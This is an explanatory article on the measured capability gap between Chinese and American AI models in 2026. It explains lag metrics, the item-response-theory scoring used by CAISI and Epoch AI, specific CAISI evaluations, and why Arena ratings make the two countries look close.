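# How Far Chinese AI Models Trail American Ones, and What Has Been Claimed About the Race

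## What it means for one country's models to be months behind

The United States and China produce nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and researchers, government testers and journalists regularly estimate how far the Chinese ones trail. Their estimates for 2026 vary widely. Stanford University's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), says the gap in performance "has effectively closed". In spring 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, put the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated four to seven months, NDTV reported. In July, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cited analysts who thought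 a single new Chinese model could cut the gap to "weeks". In November the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, still put the American labs six to nine months ahead.

Some of this disagreement is about evidence, but much of it comes from people using the same words for different measurements. The research program SPAR (2026) tracked the gap on three metrics and found that the largest gap was almost five times the smallest.

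### The developers and the tests

A frontier model is one that ranks among the most capable in the world at a given date. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) compares three American "frontier champions" with dozens of Chinese labs. The American labs that recur in the measurements, with their models in parentheses, are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini), with Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) close behind. The Chinese labs are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM), formerly Zhipu AI.

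American companies mostly keep their best models closed, so customers can use them only by sending requests to the developer's servers. Many leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. There are exceptions in both countries. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through an online interface, and OpenAI and Amazon have released open-weight models.

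Nearly every estimate of the gap relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's model included GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software. Some organizations combine many benchmarks into one index, such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models on a single scale of general capability.

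### Score gap, lag and forward lag

A score gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same test on the same date, in points or per cent. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between Chinese and American models at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% by October.

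Percentages like these are hard to interpret because strong models can all score close to the maximum on a test, however much their abilities differ. In the same evaluation that placed DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, CAISI recorded 97% for it on one set of competition mathematics problems and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

China's lag is the time since an American model first scored as high as the best Chinese model does now. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

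Converting a score gap into a lag in months requires knowing how fast the top score rises. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. An 8-point gap is a lag of about seven months at the faster rate and sixteen months at the slower one.

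Even that arithmetic is rough. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of 8 points and four months. At the usual pace, an 8-point gap would equal seven months. Either the best closed models improved faster than usual in that period, or a single release put them well past the open models' level. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point when he guessed that Moonshot's July model was about six months behind. He wrote that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

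One model can also have several lags, because it may be better at some kinds of work than others. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched its overall capabilities to those of an OpenAI model from December 2025, about six months older, and its hacking capabilities to those of an Anthropic model from February 2026, about four months older.

The forward lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Nobody can measure it, because it lies in the future. It can differ a good deal from the lag, which reflects how fast the leader made progress that the follower has since matched. The forward lag depends on how fast the follower will make the remaining progress, and on what the leader does in the meantime. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, attribute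 part of China's capability to American sources, including smuggled computing power and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If they are right, a follower's past pace is an unreliable guide to its future pace, which could change if the leader slows down or cuts off those sources.

### Reading a lag when models arrive at intervals

The definition of a lag is not easy to apply because capabilities don't rise along a smooth curve. Developers release models every few weeks or months, and a Chinese model seldom matches an American score exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) describes three ways to handle this problem.

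An analyst can count the months from the release of the nearest stronger American model, but the frontier had already passed the Chinese model's level by then, so the count tends to be too short. Counting from the nearest weaker American model tends to give too long a count, because the frontier had not yet reached that level. The third method is to fit a trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance in time between the lines. This treats the two countries alike and shows whether the distance is growing, but the result depends on the type of curve the analyst chooses, and the lines hide sudden breaks. If a new Chinese model really is a leap, a line through its predecessors will understate it.

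scaling01 used Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on July 16, 2026, as an example. Epoch AI had not yet published an index score for the model, so scaling01 computed one from preliminary results, combining Epoch AI's first tests with figures from Moonshot. The score was 155.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 153.9 to 158.2.

That score falls between two OpenAI models. GPT-5.4 Pro, the nearest stronger one, had come out in early March, which makes K3's lag 4.4 months. GPT-5.3-Codex, the nearest weaker one, had come out in early February, which makes it 5.3 months. The trend lines gave 6.1 months. A figure outside the range set by the neighboring models is possible because the lines average over many releases and give K3 itself little weight. (On the Artificial Analysis index, which leans toward coding and agent work, scaling01 got less than two months from K3's neighbors.)

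The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months reflects only the uncertainty about when the frontier passed 155.5. The uncertainty about K3's score of 155.5 is larger. Its confidence interval is 4.3 points wide, which equals nearly four months of progress at 14 points a year. Before the preliminary results came in, scaling01 had estimated K3's score at 158.3 by converting its result on the Artificial Analysis index. The difference between the two scores equals more than two months of progress at the same pace.

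To estimate the forward lag, scaling01 used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026, as the target. Its score of 161 was also an estimate, converted from Anthropic's own variant of the index. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on March 7, 2027, eleven months after the launch of Mythos Preview, with a 90% band from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. The forecast wait is a little under eight months if counted from the announcement of K3 instead.

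The forecast was too slow. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, six and a half months after the launch of Mythos Preview and before the forecast's 90% band began. StanislavKrym, a commenter replying on the forum LessWrong to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, gave K3.1 Pro's score on Epoch AI's index as 162. That is one point above Mythos Preview's estimated 161, which had an interval of 158 to 166, so it is thin evidence that the two models are equal. But a Chinese model reached the target score more than four months earlier than the trend line predicted.

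Moonshot beat the forecast by a wide margin, but its lag on this scale did not shrink. According to the same comment, GPT-5.5 Pro was the first model to exceed 162, on April 23, exactly six months before K3.1 Pro came out. Counted the same way, from the nearest stronger model, K3's lag in July was 4.4 months. The July score was preliminary, so the apparent increase may not be real.

### A lag grows every day without a release

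K3.1 Pro's lag is much shorter in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), which uses a different scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Raschka counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model matched or beat an open-weight model's score and the release of the open-weight model's weights. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level.

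On December 3 Raschka counted the lag again and got 93 days. The two models were the same, but the lag had grown by 29 days because no better open-weight model had come out in that time.

A lag therefore drops when the follower releases a better model, then grows steadily until the next one. Two people can use identical data and disagree by a month because one quotes the lag at launch and the other quotes it today. They can also disagree about the launch date. If Raschka had counted from October 23, when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro without its weights, the first figure would have been 52 days.

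A new American model, Claude Fable 5.2, widened the score gap without adding to the lag, which is still measured from the release of Fable 5.1. By December 3 it led the closed models with a score of 368, against 337 for K3.1 Pro. It also changed the target for any forward lag.

Raschka compares open-weight models with closed ones, and the result is a Chinese lag only because the leading open-weight model was Chinese. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the same date. The count also excludes any models the labs were running privately.

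### Close, catching up, overtaking, trying to win

The day after Moonshot announced K3, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) described China as "lagging by just a few months" near the top of the article and as being in a "neck-and-neck race" near the end. Claims like these conflate four statements, each of which needs its own evidence.

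"China is close" describes the gap on a single date. A lag or a score gap can support the claim if the speaker names the test and says roughly how many months count as close. People looking at similar numbers choose opposite words. In an August letter, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that Chinese models were "potentially only 3-6 months behind". In a clip played on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes China as "trailing substantially".

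Showing that China is catching up requires measuring the lag with the same method on at least two dates. UK AISI did this, and put the lag at four to seven months in 2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI's May estimate of eight months can't be combined with UK AISI's four to seven to show a trend, because the two bodies ran different tests. Bloomberg Intelligence's falling percentages show that the gap in scores has narrowed, but the lag in months may not have shrunk with it.

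The claim that China will overtake the United States is a forecast. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* made a milder one, that China would likely match American model capabilities within the year. Anthropic has published a scenario for 2028 in which China catches up or moves ahead. Supporting a forecast that China will overtake requires at least trend lines that cross and a reason to expect the trends to last. scaling01's trend lines on Epoch AI's scale never cross. A small lag isn't enough evidence, because a follower can stay four months behind indefinitely. Chinese models have been that close on Epoch AI's index at least once since 2023, but every model at the frontier in that period was American.

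"China is trying to win" is a claim about intentions, so the evidence for it lies in plans, budgets and orders, not benchmark scores. A government can pursue supremacy while its country's models are years behind, and a country's companies can catch up while its government cares mostly about putting cheap software into factories. On the same Brookings program, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", and the host, Ryan Hass, answers that the two countries differ in their goals as well as their strategies. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* describes a hearing at which one witness, Dmitri Alperovitch, declared that "we are in a race" and another, Yusuf Mahmood, put China about seven months behind. Both may be right, but a seven-month gap is not evidence that the two countries are in a race.

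## How Epoch AI and the US government calculate the lag

To say that a Chinese model from April 2026 equals an American one from August 2025, a researcher has to put both on one scale, although the two may never have been given the same tests. Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models as scores approach 100%, so testers replace them with harder ones, and nobody reruns every old model on every new test. CAISI and Epoch AI both handle this with item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from one grid of results.

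### Item response theory

CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. The data form a grid with one row for each model, one column for each task, and a success or failure in each cell. Every model has an unknown ability, written θ (theta), and every task has an unknown difficulty, written δ (delta). The probability p that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between them:

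p = σ(θ − δ)

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if the model's ability is one unit higher than the difficulty and 88% if it is two units higher. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the results in the grid most probable.

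Not every model has to take every test. Suppose one model took only the older tests, another took only the newer ones, and a third took both. Comparing the third model's scores on the two sets shows how much harder the newer tests are, which puts the first two models on the same scale.

This is the one-parameter version of the theory, in which tasks differ only in difficulty. CAISI chose it for its simplicity and strong predictive performance. It also makes gaps between models easy to interpret. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and under this formula they equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so a given gap in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales its ability scores so that a 400-point gap means ten times the odds, much as in chess ratings.

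A model with ten times the odds of solving each task may have only a modestly higher average score. For example, a benchmark might have equal numbers of easy, middling and very hard tasks, of which the weaker model solves 99%, 50% and 1%. With ten times the odds on every task, the stronger model would solve 99.9%, 91% and 9%, for an average of 67% instead of 50%. Most of the difference comes from the middling tasks, since both models solve almost all the easy ones and fail most of the hard ones.

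### Epoch AI's version

Epoch AI builds its index from scores on whole benchmarks, so it has to allow for this effect. The index keeps the logistic curve and adds a slope for each benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. If a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, its slope is steep, because a small increase in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. If it mixes trivial tasks with nearly impossible ones, the slope is shallow. A lead of ten percentage points is therefore evidence of a bigger capability gap on a shallow benchmark than on a steep one.

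The scale has two fixed points, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Because the slopes differ, a one-point difference on this index does not correspond to a fixed change in odds. Readers can interpret a score by comparing it with models above and below it whose release dates are known.

Old scores also change, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in. In the data behind Epoch AI's comparison of the United States and China, which end in December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 stood 2.2 points below OpenAI's o3. In the data Epoch AI drew in September 2026, the two models are 0.6 points apart, although neither had changed. At 14 points a year, the revision equals almost six weeks of lag.

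### The shortest and longest lags

For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available and found the last date when the leading American model was no better. It treated scores within one point as equal. It calculated an average lag of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. No Chinese model caught up with it until May 2024. Epoch AI identified that model as DeepSeek-V2 in a separate study of open-weight models, where it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

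Epoch AI did not name the model behind the minimum lag, but two releases fit. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's o1-mini, the last American record-setter it had matched. A second Chinese company, Alibaba, came equally close in July 2025, when it released Qwen3-235B-Thinking four months after the first version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI describes its rule only briefly, but only counting from the American model's release date gives a minimum near four months.

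The lag then grew again. When Epoch AI's comparison ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which was eight months old. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 became the first to do so in late January 2026, more than nine months after o3's release.

American models still set every new record in Epoch AI's later data, which run to mid-August 2026. The table applies the same rule to each model that set a Chinese record in 2026.

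| Chinese model | Released in 2026 | Index score | Last American record-setter it matched | Months since that model's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 27 | 148.2 | o3-pro, June 2025 | 7.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | March 31 | 149.4 | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | April 7 | 150.9 | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 20 | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 6.4 |
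| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | May 19 | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 16 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 5.3 |

The lag at release fell from 7.6 months in January to 5.3 in July, but release days are when the lag is lowest. It grew between releases, and in late March, just before Qwen 3.6 Plus came out, it was over nine and a half months. Averaged over every day from January 1 to August 13, the lag was 7.4 months, slightly worse than the long-run average of seven.

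Kimi K3's published score of 157.3 is almost two points higher than the preliminary 155.5 that scaling01 used, but it still falls between the same two OpenAI models. It fell about a fifth of a point short of counting as a match for the stronger one, GPT-5.4 Pro. A match would have made its lag 4.4 months instead of 5.3. One-point tolerances and irregular release dates easily move a single entry by a month, so differences of a few weeks between rows mean little. Kimi K3.1 Pro would extend the series to October, with a lag of roughly six months if the score quoted on LessWrong is right.

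### Why the open-weight lag is a partial substitute

Epoch AI has also twice measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average lag since 2023 at 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) and the average score gap at 7 points. In May 2026 it got four months and 8 points for the period since January. People often quote these figures as if they described China, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight.

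Treating the open-weight lag as the Chinese lag is a mistake for the earlier period. In 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an American open-weight model, tied with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. The open-weight lag was zero for those weeks, but Chinese models were still behind, which is one reason the average open-weight lag was half the Chinese one.

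The substitute works better for 2026, when the best open-weight models were Chinese. It still leaves out Chinese models that customers can use only through the developer's servers, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, which held the Chinese record for a week. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, because Epoch AI averaged the lag across levels of capability in October but across days, over a much shorter period, in May.

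### Why 8 points became four months

Epoch AI equated 8 points with four months instead of the usual seven, mainly because it used a more lenient standard for the time than for the points.

The 8-point gap is the difference between the best closed score and the best open-weight score, averaged over the days from January 1 to May 28. To calculate the lag in months, Epoch AI had to decide when an open-weight model had caught up with an older closed one, and it used a lenient test. It drew random samples from its benchmark results, with repeats allowed, and refitted the index to each sample, which produced many slightly different scores for every model. Epoch AI counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the samples.

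So a model can lose 95 comparisons out of 100 and still count as level. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. The lenient rule explains two of the three missing months, which leaves only about one month for unusually fast or closely spaced American releases to explain.

Under this rule, a model with few benchmark results can seem to catch up sooner than a thoroughly tested one of the same ability, because its score varies more between samples and is more likely to come out ahead in 5% of them. Six months is the better figure to compare with CAISI's estimates, which don't use this rule.

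Even so, Epoch AI thinks its estimate of the lag may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and the leading closed labs don't always release their best models.

### CAISI's first two evaluations

In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. CAISI published its first results on September 30. It had tested three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks covered capability, security and censorship.

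The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. CAISI did not give a lag in months.

In December CAISI reported on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on V3.1. How it compared with GPT-5, then three months old, depended heavily on the kind of test. Kimi scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, against GPT-5's 89.8%, and 93.1% on one set of competition mathematics, against GPT-5's 91.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40%, no better than V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. CAISI again gave no lag, and these results suggest that a single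 figure would have been hard to defend.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI first published a lag in months on May 1, 2026. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro used nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of the benchmarks were non-public. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. A few outside parties may have seen the semi-private puzzles.

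| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (non-public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (non-public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
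| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All domains | CAISI's capability scale | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI ran V4 Pro on servers it rented, using DeepSeek's recommended settings and the model's maximum reasoning effort. In agent tests, where a model uses tools over many steps, CAISI gave every model the same surrounding software and the same limit on how much text it could read and write.

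In fitting the scores, CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight and divided a domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. This matters a great deal. Over the nine benchmarks in the table, the hacking challenges and the abstract puzzles each carry a fifth of the total and PortBench carries a tenth. Those three are V4 Pro's weakest results, and together they make up half the weight. The three mathematics tests, on which V4 Pro comes close to GPT-5.5, share a fifth. (The weights in the actual fit may differ somewhat. To reach back to older models, CAISI fitted the chart behind its lag estimate to 16 benchmarks and 35 models.)

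CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and DeepSeek released V4 Pro eight and a half months later, on April 24, 2026. The trend lines through each country's best models were also roughly eight months apart.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a much smaller lag. According to CAISI, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old, on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report. CAISI's data support this for some kinds of work. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, and trailed it by one point on GPQA-Diamond. It fell well behind on the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. The two estimates differ mainly because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different tests.

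### What a gap of 460 points means

V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so the 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, and the combined margin gives a range of about 11 to 18 times.

On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. On a hard task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 61% of the time. On an easy task that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed over 99% of the time. The statistical model therefore implies that users would often notice the gap on hard requests but hardly notice it on easy ones.

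Apart from the one test on which GPT-5.5 made no mistakes, the largest ratio between the averages in the table is about 5 to 1, on the hacking challenges. Averaging easy and hard tasks together explains some of the gap between that and 14 to 1. Some may also come from a weakness of the formula, which gives each model a single level of ability, even though V4 Pro nearly equaled GPT-5.5 in mathematics and was far behind it in hacking. The 14 to 1 ratio is an average over kinds of work and may be quite wrong for any one of them.

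Measurement error adds little to the uncertainty about the lag. If GPT-5 scored about 800, the American frontier gained about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points would shift the estimated lag by about two weeks. A different choice of tests could shift it by far more, as DeepSeek's own figures show.

### GLM-5.2 and later models

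CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and judged it level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. That gap is two months shorter than V4 Pro's eight, but the difference does not necessarily mean that China gained two months in the spring.

The underlying scores don't support that conclusion. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were within about two points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks that CAISI reported for both, and V4 Pro did better on PortBench. GLM-5.2 had a clear lead only on the hacking challenges, 39% to 32%. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 with a model four months newer than GPT-5.

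CAISI had changed the tests in between. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, which had made up a whole domain and was one of V4 Pro's worst results, and added ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. Some of the apparent gain probably comes from that change. But part of it is probably real, because GLM-5.2 is 2.8 points above V4 Pro on Epoch AI's index, or a little over two months of progress at the usual pace.

Z.ai, like DeepSeek, had rated its model more highly than CAISI did. It placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released in April and May. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but the model scored 42% on PortBench, while Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in the spring.

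CAISI's next test of a Chinese model, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered only hacking. NIST, which houses CAISI, also lists a later item on GLM-5.3, a model Z.ai released on August 14.

### Objections to CAISI's tests

CAISI keeps PortBench private so that developers can't train on it, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the scores or judging whether the tasks are fair and the grading is sound. In May, CAISI promised a fuller description of the benchmark and of its statistical method.

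CAISI's main defense is that it committed to its nine benchmarks in advance. If so, it did not run extra tests and drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. But committing in advance does not prevent a tester from choosing the kinds of work it already knows American models do best. Giving hacking as much weight as mathematics is reasonable for an agency concerned with national security, but a company that wants help with its accounts might weight them quite differently.

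Private benchmarks affect the result less than one might expect, since V4 Pro's widest gap was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. However, CAISI ran only some of that benchmark's challenges and used its statistical model to estimate the results on the rest. CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only hacking benchmark in the table and has a fifth of the weight.

The second complaint is that the US government is evaluating a rival, and critics can cite the Commerce Department's own statements. When CAISI published its first evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called relying on foreign AI dangerous. The center's leadership has also been unstable. According to Khanna's August letter, one head of CAISI was ousted after four days in April, and the next resigned in July after three months.

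Political pressure does not necessarily push the results in one direction, however. Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, an omission that spares those models criticism. CAISI has also published results that favor Chinese developers. In May it found that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on most tests, the reverse of its finding about V3.1 seven months earlier.

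A hostile tester could also make a model look bad by running it badly. To rule out errors in its setup, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score for V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced two of Z.ai's scores and used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, without which the model scored 5% to 10% lower. These checks are good evidence that the models worked properly on questions with short answers, but weaker evidence that they did on agent tasks, where V4 Pro did worst on PortBench and the hacking challenges. Scores on agent tasks also depend on the software around the model, and CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers'. CAISI used the same software for every model, but it may not suit them all equally well.

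The best answer to both complaints is that Epoch AI, which is outside the government and is not assessing a rival's models, got the same result using different benchmarks. It scores V4 Pro at 149.2 and GPT-5 at 150. Like CAISI, it therefore matches V4 Pro with GPT-5, which gives a lag of eight and a half months. This agreement makes it unlikely that CAISI's figure came from biased tests.

V4 Pro was not China's best model by Epoch AI's scores. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days earlier, scored 1.8 points higher, equivalent to about a month and a half of progress at the usual pace. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, which left open whether another Chinese model was better. The eight-month estimate holds up well as a measure of DeepSeek's lag, but it is probably a month or two too long for China's lag that April.

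CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. It excluded every American model that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the unit of text by which developers charge. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks in the comparison, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

The filter makes sense for a buyer choosing between models of similar quality and price, and GPT-5.4 mini's score of 749 is close to V4 Pro's 800. But it excludes the expensive American models, so the comparison can't show how much a customer would save by switching from one of them to V4 Pro. CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the cost of failed attempts. These choices don't affect the estimate of the lag, which doesn't depend on price.

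## Why public leaderboards show near parity

CAISI and Epoch AI put the best Chinese models of spring 2026 roughly six to eight months behind the American frontier, but Stanford's AI Index, published that April, reported an American lead of only 2.7%. That figure comes from Arena, a public website where people vote on the answers of competing AI models. Other popular leaderboards also make the two countries look close, partly because of the kinds of work they count and partly because readers misunderstand the scores.

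### How Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor to Arena types a request and gets two answers side by side, without knowing which models wrote them. The visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie, and Arena treats the vote like the result of a chess game between the two models. It then looks for the set of ratings that makes all the votes most probable, assuming that a model rated A beats a model rated B with probability

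p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

This is the same formula CAISI uses, with a rival model in place of the task. Two models with equal ratings each win half the votes. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of them, and one with a 400-point lead wins 91%.

Stanford HAI used Arena's ratings from March 2026, when the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Under the formula, that 39-point difference gives the American model an expected win rate of 56%, so voters would prefer the Chinese model's answer about 44 times in 100.

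The 2.7% is 39 divided by 1,464, and it has no fixed meaning because the formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's rating without changing any prediction, and the American lead would become 1.6%. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points instead, the lead would be 8.4%. Calling 20°C twice as warm as 10°C is the same mistake, because the zero on the Celsius scale is a convention.

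Even on the existing scale, the percentage depends on which model's rating is the denominator. Stanford HAI reports the best closed model's 49-point lead over the best open-weight model as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another. Dividing by the higher rating gives 3.3%, and dividing by the lower one gives 3.4%.

### Stanford's figures since 2023

In May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points on Arena and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). A 300-point lead means winning about 85% of votes. The Chinese model in Stanford's chart for that month is ChatGLM-6B, which was far smaller than GPT-4, so the starting gap may partly reflect which Chinese models were on Arena.

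The 2025 edition of the AI Index put the American lead at 9.26% in January 2024 and 1.70% in February 2025. If the best Chinese model was rated around 1,100 in January 2024, the earlier lead was roughly 100 points, which corresponds to winning about 64% of votes.

The 2026 edition revises that month's figures to 1,400 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1,405 for OpenAI's o1. That is a 0.4% lead for o1, equivalent to winning just under 51% of votes between the two. The newer figures use "style control", Arena's correction for answers that attract votes through their length or formatting. That correction, later votes, or both may explain the revision. Either way, a difference of one percentage point between editions is not evidence that Chinese models improved or fell behind American ones.

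The American lead then grew from 5 points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026, although it fluctuated in between. Stanford HAI summed up this period by saying the gap had "effectively closed". Its figures support the claim that Chinese models have been close on Arena since early 2025, but not that they were still catching up a year later.

Some press reports made the change look more dramatic by mixing tests. The Next Web (2026) compared the 2.7% gap with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023 and described a collapse. As crypto.news explained, the older gaps came from MMLU, MATH and HumanEval, which test knowledge, mathematics and short programming tasks. Those gaps are differences between percentages of correct answers, so they can't be compared directly with the 2.7%, which comes from the ratio of two Arena ratings.

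### How a large gap in ability can produce a small gap in votes

CAISI scores models in the same units as Arena, but it put GPT-5.5 ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, about twelve times the Arena gap Stanford reported. The two comparisons cover different models, but a bigger reason for the difference is that CAISI counts the tasks a model solves, while Arena counts how often people prefer its answers.

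Two models could be as far apart as CAISI found and still look nearly equal to voters. Suppose voters choose the correct answer when only one model gets it right, and otherwise pick at random. On tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, CAISI's scores imply that GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93% of the time, so it would win about 72% of the votes. Now suppose only a quarter of requests are that hard, and both models always get the rest right. GPT-5.5's share of all votes would fall to 55%, a lead of just under 40 points on Arena.

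Real voters don't always recognize the correct answer, which would shrink the gap further. They also care about tone and clarity, which can matter a lot to users but have little to do with whether a model can do harder work.

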